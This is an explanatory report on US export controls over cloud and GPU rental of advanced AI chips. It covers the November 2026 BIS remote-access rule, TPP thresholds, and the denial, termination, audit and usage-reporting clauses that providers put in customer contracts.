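# Denial, termination, audit and usage-reporting clauses in cloud and GPU rental contracts under export controls

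## Why chip rental contracts carry export-control terms

Companies that train or run artificial intelligence models often rent the chips they need. The hardware stays in a data centre, and the customer uses it over a network, paying by the hour or under a contract that runs for months or years. Renting out computing, storage and networking on which customers run their own software is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). When the main product is access to AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the service is usually called GPU-as-a-service.

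US export controls restrict which foreign countries, companies and uses may receive sensitive goods and technology, including many of the chips that cloud and GPU providers rent out. A provider may therefore have to refuse or cut off a customer, find out who is using its machines, or report on that use. Its contract with the customer largely determines whether it can do so without owing damages.

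### What a provider rents out, and to whom

The smallest rental unit is a virtual machine, a share of a server that the provider's software divides among several customers. A bare-metal server is a whole physical machine on which the customer installs its own operating system. A reserved cluster is a group of hundreds or thousands of GPUs wired together and set aside for one customer, often on take-or-pay terms, meaning the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. The provider can find out more about how a customer uses virtual machines, because it runs the layer beneath the customer's software, than about bare metal, where it may see little more than hours, power draw and network traffic.

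Renting out chips leaves the supplier with far more control than selling them does. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan's 2023 comment to the US government, points out that a provider can shut off access at any time and already measures each customer's consumption for billing, while a seller can no longer track a chip after the sale. This argument concerns only what providers are technically able to do, and a provider that cuts off a customer may still be in breach of contract.

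Several companies can stand between a chip and its end user, the person or organisation that finally uses the computing power. A finance company may own the servers and lease them to the provider. A data centre operator supplies the building, power and cooling. The provider's customer may be a reseller, which rents capacity to rent it out again, and the end user may be two or three contracts further down. Each company normally has a contract only with its neighbours in this chain, so a provider that deals with a reseller has no contractual claim on the end user and may not know its name.

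### The basic terms of export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the EAR apply to everything located in the United States, to American-origin items anywhere, and to certain foreign-made items that have enough American content or were made using American technology. US rules can therefore apply to a chip made in Taiwan and owned by a Malaysian company. An item subject to the EAR does not always need a licence, which is BIS's permission for a transaction. That depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

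Three events can trigger a licence requirement. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country), which BIS defines in *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. Suppose a manufacturer ships servers from California to Singapore, the buyer moves them to Malaysia, and a year later their new owner hands them over to a different user there. The last step can count as a transfer even if the servers stay where they are, which makes the concept especially important for rented hardware.

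Some requirements depend on whether a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China here includes Hong Kong. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing group therefore counts as a D:5 company. The chip rules treat Macau as if it were on the list, although it is not.

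Other requirements depend on what the supplier knows. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. BIS can infer knowledge when a company disregards facts it has or decides not to look for them.

To decide which chips to control, BIS uses a measure of computing power, total processing performance (TPP). The Compute Law Blog gives the formula:

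TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Nvidia counts them the same way, and rates the main version of its H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. MacTOPS is therefore about 494.5, and TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. At 8 bits the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. The newer H200 has more memory but the same processing performance, according to IFP's think-tank report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, so its TPP is also the same. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold for control at 4,800, less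 than a third of the H100's TPP.

### The 2009 and 2014 opinions

None of these terms clearly covers rental. A customer in Shanghai can use a server in Virginia without the server leaving Virginia. In late 2008 a company asked BIS whether such a service was subject to the EAR. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity was not, because the provider does not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter of data that the customer produced on the machines and took abroad.

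BIS applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). When a foreign user runs a program on a US server without downloading it, no software is exported, though BIS noted that technology might be. The letter builds on the 2009 position, and lawyers often cite it as confirmation, but BIS was asked about software, not the rental of computing power as such.

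Both letters are based on particular facts. The 2008 applicant described a provider that could not see what application the customer was running, on a pool of machines whose allocation shifted so much that nobody could tell which computer served which user. A provider that reserves 4,000 GPUs for one named customer and sends engineers to help configure them is in a very different position.

BIS kept several prohibitions in place even for the original applicant. Under § 744.6 of the EAR, a US person needs a licence for any contract or service that the person knows will directly assist missile development in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. This applies even where no item subject to the EAR is involved. BIS later extended the section to cover support for foreign military intelligence.

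Restrictions can also come with the hardware. Some computers are exported from the United States under a licence, or a licence exception, that bars certain nationals from using them, even remotely. BIS held that such a condition still applies when the new owner uses the computer to provide a cloud service, except where the provider cannot distinguish access to one system from access to another, an exception that is hard to claim for dedicated clusters.

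Dealings with listed parties are more complicated because the US government keeps several lists with different effects. The Treasury Department's sanctions generally bar US persons from providing services, including server rental, to the people and companies they block. BIS warned the 2008 applicant that it might need a Treasury licence for some customers. BIS's own Entity List restricts exports, reexports and transfers of items to the companies named on it. Under the 2009 reasoning, a company on that list could rent the chips it could not buy, and Heim and Egan urged BIS in 2023 to stop listed entities from doing so at large scale. The list still applies to a provider that ships such a customer a server or sends it controlled software. In September 2025, BIS extended its list-based controls to affiliates of listed companies based on ownership, but it then suspended the extension, most recently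 until 10 January 2027.

The general position held for almost eighteen years. In November 2026 BIS narrowed it by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. In January of that year, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS express authority over remote access.

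### The May 2025 guidance on AI training

Before that rule, the closest BIS came to regulating the rental of AI chips was a pair of documents of 13 May 2025. In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS described three activities that might need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to a provider, in the knowledge that the provider will use them to train AI models for D:5 or Macau companies;
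- transferring chips that a provider already holds, in the knowledge that the recipient will use them for such training;
- for US persons, giving any support or performing any contract or service, in the knowledge that it may assist such training.

The last item applies most directly to rental because it doesn't require a chip to be moved or transferred. It also covers individuals, so an American engineer at a provider in Kuala Lumpur is subject to it as a US person.

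BIS's wording leaves the scope of the licence requirement unclear. The introductory sentence makes the requirement depend on knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, while the three descriptions mention only training for D:5 or Macau companies. The more natural reading is that both conditions had to hold, so a Chinese retailer's training run did not need a licence merely because the retailer was Chinese. That reading gave providers only limited reassurance, because BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the companies had broken no rule, and that suppliers may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement.

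The companion document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists eleven "red flags". Three bear especially on providers and data centres. The first is a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent the supplier cannot locate, or who will not disclose it. The second is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered, which suggests the chips are going elsewhere. The third is a provider that does not or cannot affirm that the users of its services are headquartered outside China. BIS also advised closer scrutiny of data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing these chips, enough for several thousand H100s.

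Neither document is a regulation, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) points out that such guidance has the legal effect of giving the industry "knowledge". A company that encounters a warning sign BIS has published and proceeds anyway will find it hard to plead ignorance.

BIS wrote its guidance mainly for companies that export or resell chips, but the guidance also affects rental contracts through the supply chain. BIS recommended that suppliers obtain a written attestation from any IaaS customer that it is not providing access to advanced chips for training models on behalf of D:5 or Macau companies. It also suggested an attestation that the customer will comply with the EAR and pass the same requirements on to its own customers. A provider can honestly sign the first attestation only if it has asked its customers who they are and who owns them,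 and its resellers have asked theirs. BIS counts unwillingness to attest as a possible red flag, so a provider may need export-control terms in its contracts to buy chips, regardless of what the law directly requires of it.

### What the law leaves to the contract

The duties described so far are owed by companies to the US government. They can forbid a provider to serve a customer, and they carry civil and criminal penalties. They do not settle whether the loss falls on the customer, who may have a half-finished training run, or on the provider, who may have idle chips and a loan to repay. They also do not entitle the provider to see the customer's records. BIS has legal powers to demand documents, but a provider needs a right to them in its contract.

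Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) warns cloud users who store controlled data on a provider's servers that even a carefully drafted contract will not shift the burden of export compliance to the provider. A user might recover money from a provider that broke its promises, but would still answer to the government for the violation. Similarly, if a customer falsely guarantees that it is not a D:5 company, the clause may support the provider's claim for damages and serve as evidence of care, but it does not replace a licence.

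If a contract does not mention export controls, the provider can still rely on general contract law's rules on illegality. In the United States these are mostly state law, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) is the usual summary. If a government regulation or order makes performance impracticable after the parties have signed, it normally releases the party that had to perform, unless that party was at fault or had assumed the risk. A temporary obstacle suspends the duty only while it lasts. The other party generally does not have to pay for what it does not receive, and a court can order a refund for services never rendered. If the agreed performance was unlawful from the start, courts will usually refuse to enforce it and often refuse to help either party recover what it has paid, with exceptions for innocent parties. English law reaches broadly similar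 results through its doctrines of illegality and frustration.

The doctrine may be enough in a clear case. If Congress banned all rental of advanced chips to a named company, a US court would be unlikely to order a provider to keep serving it. But most of the cases that worry providers are less clear, and in those the doctrine offers little protection.

The worst problem is timing, because without a suspension clause a provider has no safe period in which to stop the service and investigate. Illegality excuses a provider when the law forbids performance, but a suspicion that the law might forbid it is a weaker defense. Suppose a provider learns that its customer's new majority shareholder has an address in Shenzhen, and the customer has stopped answering questions. If the provider waits for proof, BIS may later conclude that it already had knowledge. If it cuts the customer off at once and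 the shareholder turns out to be a Canadian fund with a Shenzhen office, the provider has broken its contract and may owe the cost of replacement capacity.

A licence requirement is also weaker than a prohibition. Courts generally expect a party to make reasonable efforts to overcome an obstacle before relying on it as an excuse, so the provider may have to apply for a licence and wait while both sides argue over the reserved machines. The provider's defence can also be weaker if the new restriction was foreseeable. BIS has tightened its chip controls repeatedly since October 2022, and a customer's lawyer could argue that a provider that signed a three-year contract in 2026 without mentioning export controls accepted the risk of another change. In March 2026, Latham & Watkins advised cloud providers and users to write protections against remote-access restrictions into new contracts and amendments.

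Suppose a reseller has forty customers, and the law bars the provider from serving one of them. Illegality excuses the provider only for that customer. Cutting off the whole reseller would breach the contract for the other thirty-nine, unless the provider could show that it had no way to separate them. It would need the reseller's customer list to separate them, and it may have no right to see that list.

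The gap is clearest in the payments. Suppose a customer reserves 1,000 H100s for three years at $2 per GPU-hour, take-or-pay, for a total of about $52.6 million, and after one year a new rule forbids the service. The doctrine releases the provider from supplying the remaining two years and ordinarily releases the customer from paying the remaining $35 million. That may be fair if neither side was to blame, but it is a poor result for the provider if the customer had concealed its Chinese parent from the start. The provider would then need a claim for misrepresentation or a clause that keeps the payments due. Many other risks involve no illegality, so the doctrine does not help. For example, a foreign provider may fear being added to the Entity List, or its chip supplier may insist on stricter terms than the EAR.

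### Four kinds of clause

Contract drafters fill these gaps with four kinds of term, which large cloud companies and specialist GPU firms combine in different ways.

A denial clause lets the provider refuse an account, an order, an end user or extra capacity. The provider needs this clause once the parties have a framework agreement, because before then it can usually turn a customer away without giving a reason. For example, if a customer holds an option to double its cluster and a Macau company buys the customer before it exercises the option, the clause lets the provider refuse the additional GPUs.

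A suspension and termination clause lets the provider stop service that has already begun, either by blocking access while the contract continues or by ending the contract. The clause can permit this without proof of illegality, for example on a reasonable belief that continued service would require a licence. It can also specify who pays during a suspension. In the Shenzhen example, the provider would block the customer's access that afternoon, give the customer ten days to send ownership documents, and terminate the contract if none arrived.

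An audit clause gives the provider, an outside auditor or a government the right to inspect records, systems or premises. For example, a provider might send an accounting firm to a reseller's office to check the reseller's customer list against company registers and identify customers with a parent company in a D:5 country.

A usage-reporting clause requires the customer to report its use or its end users, or allows the provider to record use and pass the data to a government. For example, a reseller might submit a quarterly table of each end user's name, headquarters, ultimate parent and GPU-hours. The provider's billing data already show the total hours, but a confidentiality promise elsewhere in the contract may prevent the provider from volunteering them to BIS, and the clause can remove that obstacle.

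When a reseller is involved, all four types of clause depend on a flow-down clause, which requires the reseller to include the same duties in its customer contracts. Without one, the reseller may have no right to make end users identify themselves, even if the provider is entitled to ask who they are.

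## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

Since 19 November 2026, chips in a foreign data centre may need a US licence because of who rents them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced this requirement as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication but is open to public comment until 19 January 2027. Its central provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, covers data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to D:5 or Macau companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and tightens checks on the factories that make and package advanced chips. It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS never enforced.

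The rule regulates the chips themselves, by making their shipment and later use depend on who gets access to them. BIS did not withdraw its 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule "materially narrows" that opinion but does not "entirely upend" it.

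### Which chips and data centres the rule covers

Under § 744.24, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer (in-country) advanced chips if it has knowledge that they are for a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate TPP" to or for D:5 or Macau companies. The data centre can be in any country. The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as one on data centres in countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre in Norway can therefore fall under § 744.24 if it serves a Beijing company, but not if it serves only Japanese companies.

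According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers everything under export control classification number 3A090, the code for advanced chips on BIS's control list, except high-bandwidth memory. It also covers computers that contain such chips (4A090), products that contain them but are listed elsewhere, for example because they perform encryption, and related software and technology. Following a recent executive order, BIS writes "super intelligence" where its older rules had "artificial intelligence", but the new term does not limit the rule to some future class of AI.

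Foreign-made servers get no exemption for having little American content. A foreign product normally falls outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than a small share of its value, usually 25%. Providers cannot use this de minimis rule here, so if a Taiwanese manufacturer builds a server around a covered US-origin chip, the chip stays under US control whatever the rest of the server is worth. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which brings advanced chips made abroad with American technology under the EAR.

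The rule covers more uses than BIS's policy statement of May 2025, which concerned the training of AI models. Section 744.24 regulates access to computing power, and BIS justifies it by citing the danger of Chinese companies "training or running" advanced models. A provider may need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Jakarta to a Chinese retailer, even if the retailer uses them only to run a customer-service chatbot.

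Only one of the rule's exceptions is based on the type of use. It covers "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media user sees next. BIS considers these less dangerous to national security. The exception is hard for a provider to apply because it depends on what the customer's software does. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a provider of bare-metal servers might see much the same power draw in both cases. Some recommender systems also use the same kinds of neural network as language models, so even an honest customer may be unsure whether the exception covers a new project.

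BIS will review licence applications case by case, which means there is no presumption of denial. But the provider and customer have little basis for predicting its decision.

### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

Since TPP is a property of a single chip, a provider gets the aggregate by multiplying it by the number of chips and adding up the results for different models. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold is:

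12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

The number of chips is the same for the H200. Nvidia rates the newer B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros. Its TPP is therefore 4,500 × 8, or 36,000, which puts the threshold at about 333 chips. Providers usually rent these chips in servers of eight, so a customer could have up to 94 H100 servers or 41 B200 servers without exceeding the limit.

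Renting 758 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $13 million a year. Many small customers will never rent close to that many, but a company that rents a reserved cluster easily could. The 1,000-chip contract in the previous section's example amounts to 15.8 million TPP.

TPP also measures speed, not the amount of work done. A customer that rents 700 H100s for three years stays below the threshold, while one that rents 2,000 for a weekend appears to exceed it. Usage reports in GPU-hours, the unit most providers bill in, therefore can't show whether a provider has crossed the threshold, because 500 chips running for a month use as many GPU-hours as 1,000 running for half a month. The provider needs a record of the largest number of chips the customer could use at once.

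Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or across "linked data centers", sites that operate as "a unified whole" because their networks let them pool capacity, divide up work and copy data. For example, a provider might rent a Shanghai company 500 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta. If the two sites run as separate systems, each is below the limit, but if one scheduling program assigns the customer's jobs to whichever site has free chips, the total is probably 900 and the provider needs a licence. Large cloud companies connect most of their sites in some way, so they will have to decide how much sharing makes them "a unified whole". The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves D:5 or Macau companies from the rest.

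### Whether to count each customer separately

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same data centre. No single company has more than 4.8 million TPP, but together they have about 14.2 million. Whether the provider needs a licence depends on whether it has to count the three companies' chips together.

BIS's explanation of the rule supports both counting each customer's chips separately and adding all customers' chips together. It first describes the control as applying to a data centre that gives a significant volume of computing power "to or for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In discussing later changes of use and existing services, it refers to significant volumes supplied to "companies". Among the law firms' summaries, Wiley Rein's uses "an entity" and Morrison Foerster's uses "companies". The word "aggregate"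 does not help much, since it could refer to either total.

The rule's purpose somewhat supports counting chips separately for each customer. BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models, and three unrelated companies with 300 chips each cannot pool them for a training run unless they cooperate. But a combined count is harder to evade, because with separate counts a group could spread its orders over companies whose common ownership is hard to trace. Morrison Foerster's advice to separate capacity for D:5 and Macau customers as a group also makes most sense if the provider has to add their chips together.

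The wording does not make clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all D:5 and Macau customers together. Morrison Foerster highlights both the threshold and the method of aggregation as subjects for public comment. Until BIS clarifies the point or answers a provider's request for an advisory opinion, the cautious course is to count all D:5 and Macau customers together. A provider that does this may turn away business it could lawfully have accepted, but if it counts by customer and that reading is wrong, it may have broken the EAR.

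### How a provider can transfer chips that stay where they are

Export rules can still apply to a provider that already has its chips, because a change of end use can be a transfer (in-country), and BIS applies this to rental. If a foreign data centre starts supplying significant computing power to D:5 or Macau companies after the chips have arrived, BIS says that "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must get a licence. Morrison Foerster add that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export.

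If a Malaysian provider imported 2,000 B200s for a Japanese carmaker and the carmaker gives up 500 of them, the provider may want to rent those 500 to a company in Hangzhou. Under § 744.24, giving that company access puts the chips to a new, restricted end use, even though they stay in their racks. The provider therefore needs a licence before it opens the account.

The same thing can happen more gradually. A Chinese customer with 700 H100s may exercise an option for 100 more. A reseller with 1,000 H100s may replace its Korean customers with Chinese ones, which counts because the rule covers indirect as well as direct access. Or a Chinese group may buy a Singapore start-up that already rents 800 H100s. In the last case the provider does nothing, and it is less clear who makes the transfer and when. The requirement depends on knowledge at the time of the transaction, so a provider that learns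 of the takeover from the news three weeks later has a reasonable defence for those three weeks, but a much weaker one if it keeps the service running after that.

BIS's phrase "the owner, operator … or other party" also leaves it somewhat unclear who should apply when a finance company owns the servers and leases them to the provider. The lease will have to specify which of them applies and require the other to supply information.

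The control does not cover rentals of chips that have never left the United States. BIS describes it as applying to data centres "wherever located", but it still requires an export, reexport or transfer (in-country). Delivering servers from California to Virginia is not an export, and a transfer (in-country) can only take place within a foreign country. A Chinese company can therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under § 744.24, but renting 1,000 in Johor would trigger the requirement. Sanctions and the limits on US persons' activities still apply to the American provider, but it can continue to rely on the 2009 opinion for ordinary commercial use.

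### The 90 days for existing services

BIS treats existing services differently. A data centre that supplied significant computing power to D:5 or Macau companies before the rule's publication, and wants to continue, must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 (90 days after 19 November 2026) or "face future export restrictions". The exception for recommender systems appears to apply here too, since BIS states it directly after the 90-day provision.

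The provider has to obtain the licence in that time, not just apply for it. An older executive order gives the US government up to 90 days to decide an ordinary application, not counting some delays. Even a provider that applied on the first day could therefore reach February without an answer. A provider that applies in early December has about 74 days left.

BIS warns that a data centre without a licence may face restrictions on future exports, which could stop the provider from buying American chips or getting spare parts for those it has. BIS does not say that the provider must cut off its customer on 17 February, probably because the change of end use took place before the rule existed, so an unchanged service involves no new transfer for BIS to license.

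The legal excuse of impracticability may not protect a provider that stops service because of the rule. The rule permits the service to continue, although the provider would then lose its future supply of chips. If the provider stops performing a take-or-pay contract in February to protect its next order from Nvidia, the customer can argue that performance was still possible and that the provider put its own growth first. The provider therefore needs an express right to stop, which a contract signed in 2025 may not contain.

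### What the contract has to allow

The rule directly requires providers and their suppliers to get a licence where § 744.24 or the five-country requirement applies, and to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including on direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. For shipments to US-headquartered companies in the five countries, the exporter must file reports to avoid the licence requirement.

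Due diligence covers more of a customer's ownership than the licence test does. The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Dutch company with a 12% shareholder in Shenzhen is not a D:5 company. The provider is still supposed to find out about the shareholder, because a minority holding can carry control rights or be part of a larger, hidden stake. BIS's summary gives no minimum shareholding for this check.

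None of this amounts to an order to put a particular clause in a customer contract. A provider could comply without one if its customers always answered questions truthfully and agreed to leave when asked. Since it cannot count on that, each part of the rule makes some contractual power prudent:

| Part of the rule | Power the provider needs | Why the law alone is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence on ownership | Disclosure of the ultimate parent and of direct and indirect owners, with documents | Company registers often stop at a nominee or an offshore holding company |
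| Later changes of use | Notice of a change of control before it takes effect | The customer may know of a sale months before the provider does |
| 12,000,000 TPP threshold | A cap on the number of chips available at once, including under options | The customer may have a contractual right to more |
| Linked data centres | A right to choose and change the site where the customer's work runs | The contract may promise pooled capacity |
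| Indirect access | A ban on subletting without consent, or a duty to name every end user | The provider has no contract with the reseller's customers |
| Recommender exception | A limit on permitted use and a right to check it | The provider may not see what the chips are computing |
| 90 days for existing services | A right to stop or shrink the service before 17 February 2027 | The rule may not excuse a breach of contract |
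| Licence applications and reports | Permission to give customer information to BIS | A confidentiality clause may forbid it |

A provider does not need all of these clauses for every customer. A provider with only 300 H100s in total cannot exceed the threshold, so it does not need a capacity cap. One that turns away all D:5 and Macau companies does not need to count their chips, but it relies more on customers disclosing their ownership and giving notice of takeovers. The full set is most useful to a large provider that wants to keep its smaller Chinese customers.

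A right to reduce capacity may often be better than a right to terminate. If the only Chinese customer in a data centre has 1,000 H100s, the provider can take back 250 and leave the service running at about 11.9 million TPP. Both sides lose less than they would from termination. But an ordinary termination clause may not permit a partial cut, and a customer whose training run needs all 1,000 chips may have little use for 750. The contract should specify whether the customer can leave after such a cut.

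### Chips sent to the five countries

The second part of the rule applies whether or not a Chinese customer is involved. BIS now requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer (in-country) advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for BIS's country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These groups include China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

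A Malaysian provider that serves only Malaysian hospitals therefore needs a licence for its next shipment of chips, whatever their total TPP. It will probably have to tell BIS who its customers are, and BIS can attach conditions to the licence. If those conditions limit who may use the chips, the provider will have to write them into its rental contracts.

The requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States, as long as someone files the necessary reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes these as monthly reports by the US-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster place the duty on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. In practice, a server manufacturer selling to an American provider in Johor will need information from that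 provider, so the purchase contract has to require the provider to supply it every month. The exclusion removes only the five-country requirement, so § 744.24 still applies if the same provider rents 1,000 of its H100s to a Beijing company.

Because the requirement covers transfers within the five countries, it matters whether a new tenant counts as a new end user of the chips. If so, a provider might need a licence whenever it rents a dedicated cluster to a new customer, for example when a provider in Singapore moves 200 GPUs from a Korean tenant to an Indian one. The better argument is that the provider remains the end user, because under the 2009 opinion the tenant receives computing power and not the chip. BIS also wrote a special provision to cover new rentals to D:5 and Macau companies, which it would hardly have needed in these countries if every change of tenant already counted as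 a change of end user. A provider whose chips arrived under a licence should still check the licence's conditions, which may be stricter.

BIS also says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could face Entity List designations or temporary bans on exports to them. A provider can therefore lose access to chips because its government tolerates evasion by other companies. A customer contract cannot remove that risk, but it can set who bears the cost. The rule provides a conditional 30-day transition for shipments already on their way when it took effect.

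### Disputes over the rule

#### Earlier deployments

The dispute with the largest consequences for existing contracts is over the legal status of earlier data centre deployments. Morrison Foerster call the rule's statements on this "significant but contestable". BIS presents § 744.24 as "a logical extension" of a control that already required a licence to send chips anywhere in the world for a D:5 or Macau company. Crowell & Moring (2026) trace that control to 17 November 2023.

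Much depends on the meaning of "for". Suppose a Malaysian provider bought 4,000 H100s in 2025 because a Chinese company had agreed to rent all of them. One view is that the chips were for the Chinese company, so the supplier should have had a licence. The other is that they were for the provider, which owned and operated them. On this view, the Chinese company bought only computing power, and BIS had said since 2009 that this was not an export. Providers can also argue that the new rule would have been largely unnecessary if the first view were right.

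Both sides can find support in BIS's own guidance. On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) reaffirmed that the older requirement applied to D:5 and Macau companies' subsidiaries abroad, even though it was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. It also said that genuine data centre operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR did not have to stop using chips. An operator can cite that second statement in its defence, but the statement does not settle the central question of whether the operator's activities were consistent with the EAR.

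The EAR forbid companies to use or service an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. If the first view is right, a provider could break the law now by continuing to run those 4,000 chips, even for a different customer. The 90-day procedure would also be risky, because a provider that applies to continue a service tells BIS that the service exists and when it began. A provider with such a contract needs legal advice on whether to make a voluntary disclosure before it applies.

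#### Authorship and authority

BIS announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and said that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had directed and written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Shortly before publication, however, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the Commerce Department was completing the rule.

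Other departments often take part in export-control rules, and Commerce issued this one in its own name, so its origin alone is unlikely to make it invalid. The more immediate problem is that providers will take their questions about linked data centres and how to count customers to BIS, whose staff may not have chosen the rule's wording.

A more serious legal objection is that BIS exceeded its powers. Even FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls and wants Congress to act, argued in June, before the rule, that BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreign companies use controlled chips through the cloud. Writing about an earlier chip rule in January, the law firm Gibson Dunn said that making chip exports depend on who uses a provider's services "approaches the boundary of BIS's mandate".

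BIS would answer that § 744.24 regulates goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR, covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and it defines a transfer to include a change of end use. BIS has long required licences for items that otherwise need none when the buyer intends a dangerous use. This argument is strong for new shipments. It is weaker for a foreign provider that bought its chips years ago without conditions and has since changed tenants, and weakest for the threat against services that have not changed.

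A court may not decide soon whether the rule is valid. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 Act to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. The same Act excludes most of the usual grounds for challenging a regulation in court, so a provider would probably have to argue that BIS exceeded its authority under the Act or violated the Constitution. Few companies that depend on BIS for licences will want to be the first to sue it. If a contract lets a provider stop service only when the law "validly" forbids it, the provider would have to wait for a court ruling that may never come.

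#### Threshold and enforcement

The threshold is low for a commercial contract but still allows serious AI work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which match the H100's processing performance but have slower connections between chips. A cluster of 758 chips could do that much computing in about five months. Leading models now take far more computing power than V3 did, so the limit makes the largest training runs harder but leaves useful smaller ones possible.

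A customer can also divide its orders among providers. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of four unrelated providers, it has 2,800 chips and about 44 million TPP, but no single provider has exceeded the threshold. Training one large model across four distant sites is difficult, but the company can easily split up separate experiments or the work of running a finished model for users. The definition of linked data centres might cover clusters that the customer has connected, but a provider may have no way of knowing about the other three. Each provider can ask customers to declare whether they will combine its chips with capacity elsewhere.

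The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argued before the rule appeared that the success of cloud controls would depend partly on their scope and on how technically robust their enforcement was. Section 744.24 does little to make enforcement technically robust. It relies on companies to identify their customers, and a customer can defeat those checks with a false ownership chart as easily as it can defeat controls on physical shipments. However, a rental provider that discovers the deception can still act, if its contract allows it.

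EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule's text. A provider with business in China may also have to consider how the Chinese government will react to its refusing service as the US rule requires.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would regulate remote access more directly by making it a separate regulated event alongside exports, reexports and transfers. According to Latham & Watkins, the Act would let BIS control foreign persons' access, through the internet or cloud services, to items subject to the EAR. BIS could then require a licence without first finding a shipment or a change of end use in a foreign country.

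The bill would therefore close the gap for chips in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill aims to bring certain foreign access to US-hosted computing power under export-control authority, and expects this to require more know-your-customer checks. A provider in Virginia would then need much the same contractual powers as one in Johor. The bill would also answer much of the objection that BIS lacks authority over rental abroad.

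According to Baker McKenzie, it would authorise BIS to extend controls to remote access after a determination that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. It would not itself forbid any rental. BIS would still have to write rules specifying which chips, customers and amounts of computing power need a licence, and those rules might not keep the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

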